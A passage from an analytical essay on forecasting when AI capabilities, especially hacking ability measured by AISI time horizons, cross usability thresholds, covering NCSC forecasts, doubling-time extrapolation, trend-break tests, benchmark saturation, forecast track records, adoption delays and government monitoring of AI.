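The NCSC's 2024 forecast is hard to score. AI may well have increased attacks slightly by January 2026 without anyone being able to measure its effect, since criminals don't report which tools they use. If the forecast was for a noticeable rise, the date was too early.

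The NCSC assessment of May 2025 did better. It predicted more frequent and more intense attacks, and correctly identified known vulnerabilities as the main target. According to Tech Monitor, the NCSC also expected attackers to exploit flaws sooner after disclosure, and the gap to widen between organisations that kept up with the threat and those that did not. These predictions were broad enough to be fairly likely to come true, but the NCSC made them about 16 months before the rise, when AISI had not yet published any trend in hacking ability. They also described the attacks more accurately than the later range results did.

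The third forecast comes from a speech by Horne, reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Within five months, Horne said that attackers could already exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. The NCSC had therefore expected change too early in 2024 and too late in 2026.

Its newest projections also run to 2028. Martin reported that by then it expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations, and thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90 percent. Given how quickly the June forecast began to come true, these developments seem more likely to arrive before 2028 than after it.

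NCSC officials are more divided about who will benefit. The annual review concludes that defenders will keep the structural advantage because they own their systems and can change them. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expects attackers to gain more in the short term. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed exploit does the attacker little harm, while a defender's AI can shut down the business it is supposed to protect. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents, but Chismon warned in September that organisations could not yet rely on such systems.

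## How to date a crossing and estimate the delay before wide use

A forecast of when people will widely use an AI ability needs two estimates: when the best system will be good enough for the job, and how long adoption will take after that. Published scores help with the first estimate. The second depends mainly on what else has to change before people can use the system.

### The steps

1. **Name the use.** "Hacking" is too broad to forecast. "Taking over an undefended company network without human help" is specific enough.
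2. **Set a usability threshold at an operating point.** For a face search this means a miss rate at a stated false positive rate, and for an AI agent a success rate at a stated computing budget. A law or a tender may supply the number. Attackers don't publish tenders, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a substitute that AI developers use. Experts name a skill that attackers currently lack, such as the laboratory technique a novice would need to make a biological weapon, and evaluators test whether a model can supply it.
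3. **Find the nearest series of scores.** METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.
4. **Fit the trend.** If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so forecasters usually fit a line to the logarithm.
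5. **Extrapolate to the threshold.**
6. **Add a delay for adoption.**

The fifth step needs only one formula. If a time horizon doubles every D months, then after t months it is 2^(t ÷ D) times its current level. Setting this equal to the target and solving for t gives

**time to crossing = doubling time × log2(target ÷ current level).**

The logarithm counts the doublings still needed. For a falling error rate, use the halving time and divide the current level by the target.

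An error in the doubling time changes the estimated wait for a crossing in proportion, while an error in the current level shifts it by a fixed amount. If the true level is twice the measured one, the crossing comes one doubling time sooner. The way the curve is fitted can cause errors in the level. METR thinks its 80 percent horizons should perhaps be about 20 percent higher, though it is very unsure of the figure. That would bring a crossing forward by about a quarter of a doubling time. Choosing the wrong series matters much more, because a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years if horizons double every four months.

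### A worked example with hacking tasks

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes on hacking tasks. If a use requires 80 percent reliability on tasks of eight hours, a full working day, the horizon must grow 30-fold, which takes about 4.9 doublings. The table uses AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, from November 2025 and February 2026.

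| Target at 80 percent success | Doublings from 16 minutes | At 8 months per doubling | At 4.7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.9 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 8 hours | 4.9 | 39 months | 23 months |
| 40 hours | 7.2 | 58 months | 34 months |

The eight-hour crossing would therefore come around January 2029 at the slower rate, or September 2027 at the faster one. AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction.

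By May 2026, eight months after Sonnet 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 had solved five. If these results mean that a model had crossed the threshold, it did so at least 15 months ahead of the faster forecast.

Six tasks are too few to establish that. A model that could solve only 61 percent of all such tasks would still solve six out of six about one time in 20. By that standard, Mythos Preview's perfect score rules out success rates below about 60 percent, but the model would have to solve 14 out of 14 tasks to rule out rates below 80 percent.

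The six tasks are much better evidence that the trend was too slow. At 4.7 months per doubling, the best 80 percent horizon in April 2026 would have been about 40 minutes. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's software tasks, a model with that horizon would solve about 35 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its chance of solving all six would be less than 1 in 500. That chance would be higher if the tasks happened to suit AI models, or if experts had overestimated how long they take. Even so, a reader in May 2026 could fairly conclude that progress had been faster than both forecasts predicted, but not that any model had reached 80 percent on eight-hour tasks.

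All these figures assume the institute's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institute estimated that a limit of 50 million would increase the horizon sevenfold, which is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the faster rate. An attacker willing to spend more on computing would therefore cross the same threshold about a year earlier.

### How to tell a break in the trend from noise

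After a surprisingly good result, a forecaster has to decide whether the trend has changed. The usual method, the Chow test, compares one straight line through all the points with two separate lines, one before a possible break and one after. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

F = [(E1 − E2) ÷ 2] ÷ [E2 ÷ (n − 4)]

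Here E1 is the sum of squared errors around the single line, E2 is the sum around the two lines, and n is the number of models. A large F is evidence of a break. If the analyst doesn't know the date of the break and tries every possible one, the largest F will often be high by chance. A fair test compares it with the largest F from the same search on simulated data without a break.

In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues used this test on a benchmark of how well AI models choose machine learning experiments. Their main measure compares the computing a model used with the computing human experts needed to get an equally good result. It doubled every 14 months until GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, and has doubled every 3 months since. The break was statistically significant, and fitting two lines instead of one cut unexplained variation from 18 to 4 percent.

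However, when the team measured the quality of the final result in the same runs, that measure doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, and the apparent break was small enough to arise by chance about 12 percent of the time. A forecaster therefore has to decide which measure is closer to the intended use before asking whether progress has sped up. The date of the break is also uncertain. When Jaffe and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the best break date was the release of GPT-5.2 in only 48 percent of cases.

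*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested how soon such a method would detect a change by simulating a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. The method usually detected the doubling within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. If real accelerations occurred in one period out of five and the method caught them all, about 60 percent of its alarms would still be false, because periods without an acceleration are more common. Most alerts from a street camera can be wrong for the same reason.

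On real scores, the method found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold increase that Ho and colleagues required to count a break. The break was probably real, since METR's horizons also grew faster that year and the first reasoning models appeared in September. A second series or a known technical cause is often more convincing evidence of a break than a better statistical test on the same few points.

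The problem matters in practice because some companies' safety policies set capability thresholds in terms of faster AI progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes checking these thresholds by fitting a trend to each company's benchmark scores and comparing its newest model with the one before. A trend fitted over more years is more precise, but if progress has already sped up, including the slow early years makes the next model look more exceptional. Comparing only two models also makes the result very sensitive to one lucky score.

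### Saturation and the move to harder tests

Saturation can hide a crossing because scores near the top of a test hardly move. Doubling a model's odds of success raises a score of 50 percent to 67 percent, but a score of 98 percent only to 99 percent. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Claude Opus 4.6's 98 percent success rate on METR's 82 shortest tasks adds almost no information about its time horizon. If the usability threshold lies above the range a test can measure, which for METR's test ended at about 16 hours in May 2026, a reader can't tell whether the best model has just missed it or passed it long ago.

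When a benchmark no longer separates the best models, developers usually replace it with a harder version, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This makes current models easier to compare, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. If the best score was 95 percent on the old test and is 60 percent on the new one, the two numbers alone don't show how much the models have improved.

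The solution is to run some of the same models on both tests. Ho and colleagues did this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their statistical model assigns each AI model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts a score of 50 percent when the two are equal. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two. The links are weakest for the newest benchmarks, which few models do well on. Forecasts start from this end of the scale, where Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated difficulty.

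Jaffe and colleagues joined their results in a similar way. They compared each model with whichever reference was closest in time: GPT-4, human experts or Claude Opus 5.0. They linked these references through models that could be compared with two of them, but the size of the link varied up to ninefold between tasks. A series can therefore continue after a change of test, but each join adds uncertainty.

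Joining the tests doesn't guarantee that the trend continues on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian argue that tasks beyond METR's current maximum of about 30 hours could be unusually easy or hard for AI relative to the time they take people. The same problem could affect the start of the worked example. METR's tasks hardly get more difficult between 2 and 30 minutes. If hacking tasks are similar, the first of the 4.9 doublings, from 16 minutes to about half an hour, was much easier than the rest.

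### How well benchmark forecasts have done

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) made one of the better forecasts. The paper extrapolated the ratings that models earn when people vote between their answers, then converted those ratings into benchmark scores. It predicted that the best agents would reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, around March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent in April 2026.

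The central date was close, but the 95 percent range ran from October 2025 to September 2027. The range for matching human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, was almost eight years wide. The forecast also depended heavily on the software around the model. Pimpale and colleagues did not expect a score of 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified until January 2028 with a simple set-up.

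They had first tested several methods on older scores, fitting each to early models and predicting the scores of later ones. The method they chose had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the best models, compared with 12.5 for predictions from release dates alone. Some of these tests covered forecasts only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence about forecasts for the following year.

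Most of the other forecasts were too slow. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fitted METR's trend to models released before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. All eight later models on the frontier beat the resulting predictions, typically by a factor of 3.6. At seven months per doubling, the forecast was about 13 months behind. Ho and colleagues found a smaller error in the same direction when they extrapolated their combined scale from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived.

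A forecast of a slowdown did worse. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of METR's 15 leading models and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. The best horizons were then around one and a half to two hours, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. Ge and colleagues said they were showing how easily the data could support a different curve, not offering a rigorous forecast. They were right, since an exponential and the early part of an S-curve look much alike. For the same reason, this curve's failure doesn't rule out a later plateau.

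Recent data are generally the better guide. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), repeating the latest score gave errors about a third smaller than using the historical average when forecasting a year ahead, and about a fifth smaller when forecasting a month ahead. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Changing how past scores are weighted doesn't solve this problem. The fall in face search errors between 2013 and 2018 was such a breakthrough.

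### How fast people adopt what works

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change their procedures, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Factories likewise gained little from electric motors until owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took decades.

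People who expect fast diffusion point out that an AI model reaches its users over the internet. A company that already pays for a coding agent can use a better model on the day it comes out, without buying equipment or installing anything. Agents can also do some of the work of adapting to a customer's systems.

Figures for 2025 and 2026 support both sides, depending on what one counts. *The Customer Is the Builder* found 16.46 million public code changes credited to AI tools on GitHub in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. Changes in how programmers label their work may explain some of this rise. They probably don't explain all of it, because total code uploads also rose by 80 percent in the year to early 2026, compared with an earlier average of 15 percent.

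Spending on software has changed much less. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of US software investment that went into programs companies wrote for their own use fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent, while the share for packaged software grew from 46.3 to 49.6 percent, according to the same study. The official statistics value in-house software by what its developers earn, so they would not show a doubling of output if pay stayed the same. In a 2026 survey of developers whose companies build software in-house, only 18.6 percent said they were replacing a paid product. But in a McKinsey survey that spring, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. A single such decision was enough to be counted, and it need not reduce total spending much.

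The Craft suite, a set of open-source replacements for programs such as Photoshop and Excel, shows that software can be written quickly and still not be ready to replace existing programs. Its developers and their agents produced 12 applications with 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. By the project's own ratings, the typical application was only half ready for real work.

Individual programmers can therefore change tools within months, while their employers may take years to change what they buy. The delay in the sixth step should be the time taken by the slowest change the use requires. If users only have to accept an update, a few months is a reasonable guess. If an organisation has to buy cameras, rewrite contracts or wait for a law, the delay could be several years, and better scores will do little to shorten it. The delay can also be negative, because people who can easily discard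 bad results may adopt a system before it reaches the forecaster's threshold.

### Continuous monitoring by governments

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments measure AI continuously so that new uses would surprise them less often. They wanted governments to follow research and benchmark scores, test systems already on sale, and track adoption and harm. In one of their main examples, they suggested that watching progress in computer vision could have alerted governments to the commercial use of face recognition years earlier. They also wanted to turn occasional audits, such as NIST's 2019 demographic report, into a steady stream of results.

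They recommended starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a specific policy need, because a measurement team could easily produce figures that no policymaker used. They also thought governments should run the core of the work themselves, so that officials would set its aims and gain technical skill.

One objection is that face recognition is unusually easy to test, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and the US government already had millions of labelled pictures. Tests of how persuasive a model is or how good its research ideas are have no comparable set of correct answers, and governments have no special supply of data on either. A fixed test is also less useful for a language model if developers can train on it or the model can recognize it. Critics therefore suggest that governments pay universities and companies to develop benchmarks, for example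 through prizes.

The objection is strong for persuasion and research judgment but much weaker for hacking, where a model either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't. Governments also have some advantages in testing hacking ability, including access to unreleased models and classified knowledge of real attacks. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments could respond to rapid progress in AI-assisted attacks by spending more on defence. Britain has since done roughly that, although its planned network of defensive agents is still at an early stage.

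AISI has carried out much of the testing half of the proposal. It tests new models repeatedly, publishes trends and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. However, its monitoring isn't fully public, and outsiders saw the 4.7-month doubling time only after two models had exceeded that trend. The United States has been more secretive, with a classified hacking benchmark whose results officials can use as an early warning but companies and the public can't.

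Governments have made less progress on measuring adoption and harm. The National Cyber Security Centre, for example, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but gave no number. The best figures on coding agents come from GitHub, software companies and private surveys. Without regular measurements of use, a forecaster can't estimate the adoption delay well, even with good capability scores.

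Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did not adopt their proposal, policymakers would be caught by surprise and make hurried, imprecise laws, and industry would pay for monitoring that suited its commercial interests. The sudden export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 fit the first prediction fairly well, though they were an executive action and not a law. Industry does fund some of the monitoring. Google DeepMind paid for the work by Ho and colleagues, and two of its employees were co-authors. But the team published its code and reported its method's high false alarm rate, so the research does not appear designed to serve a sponsor.
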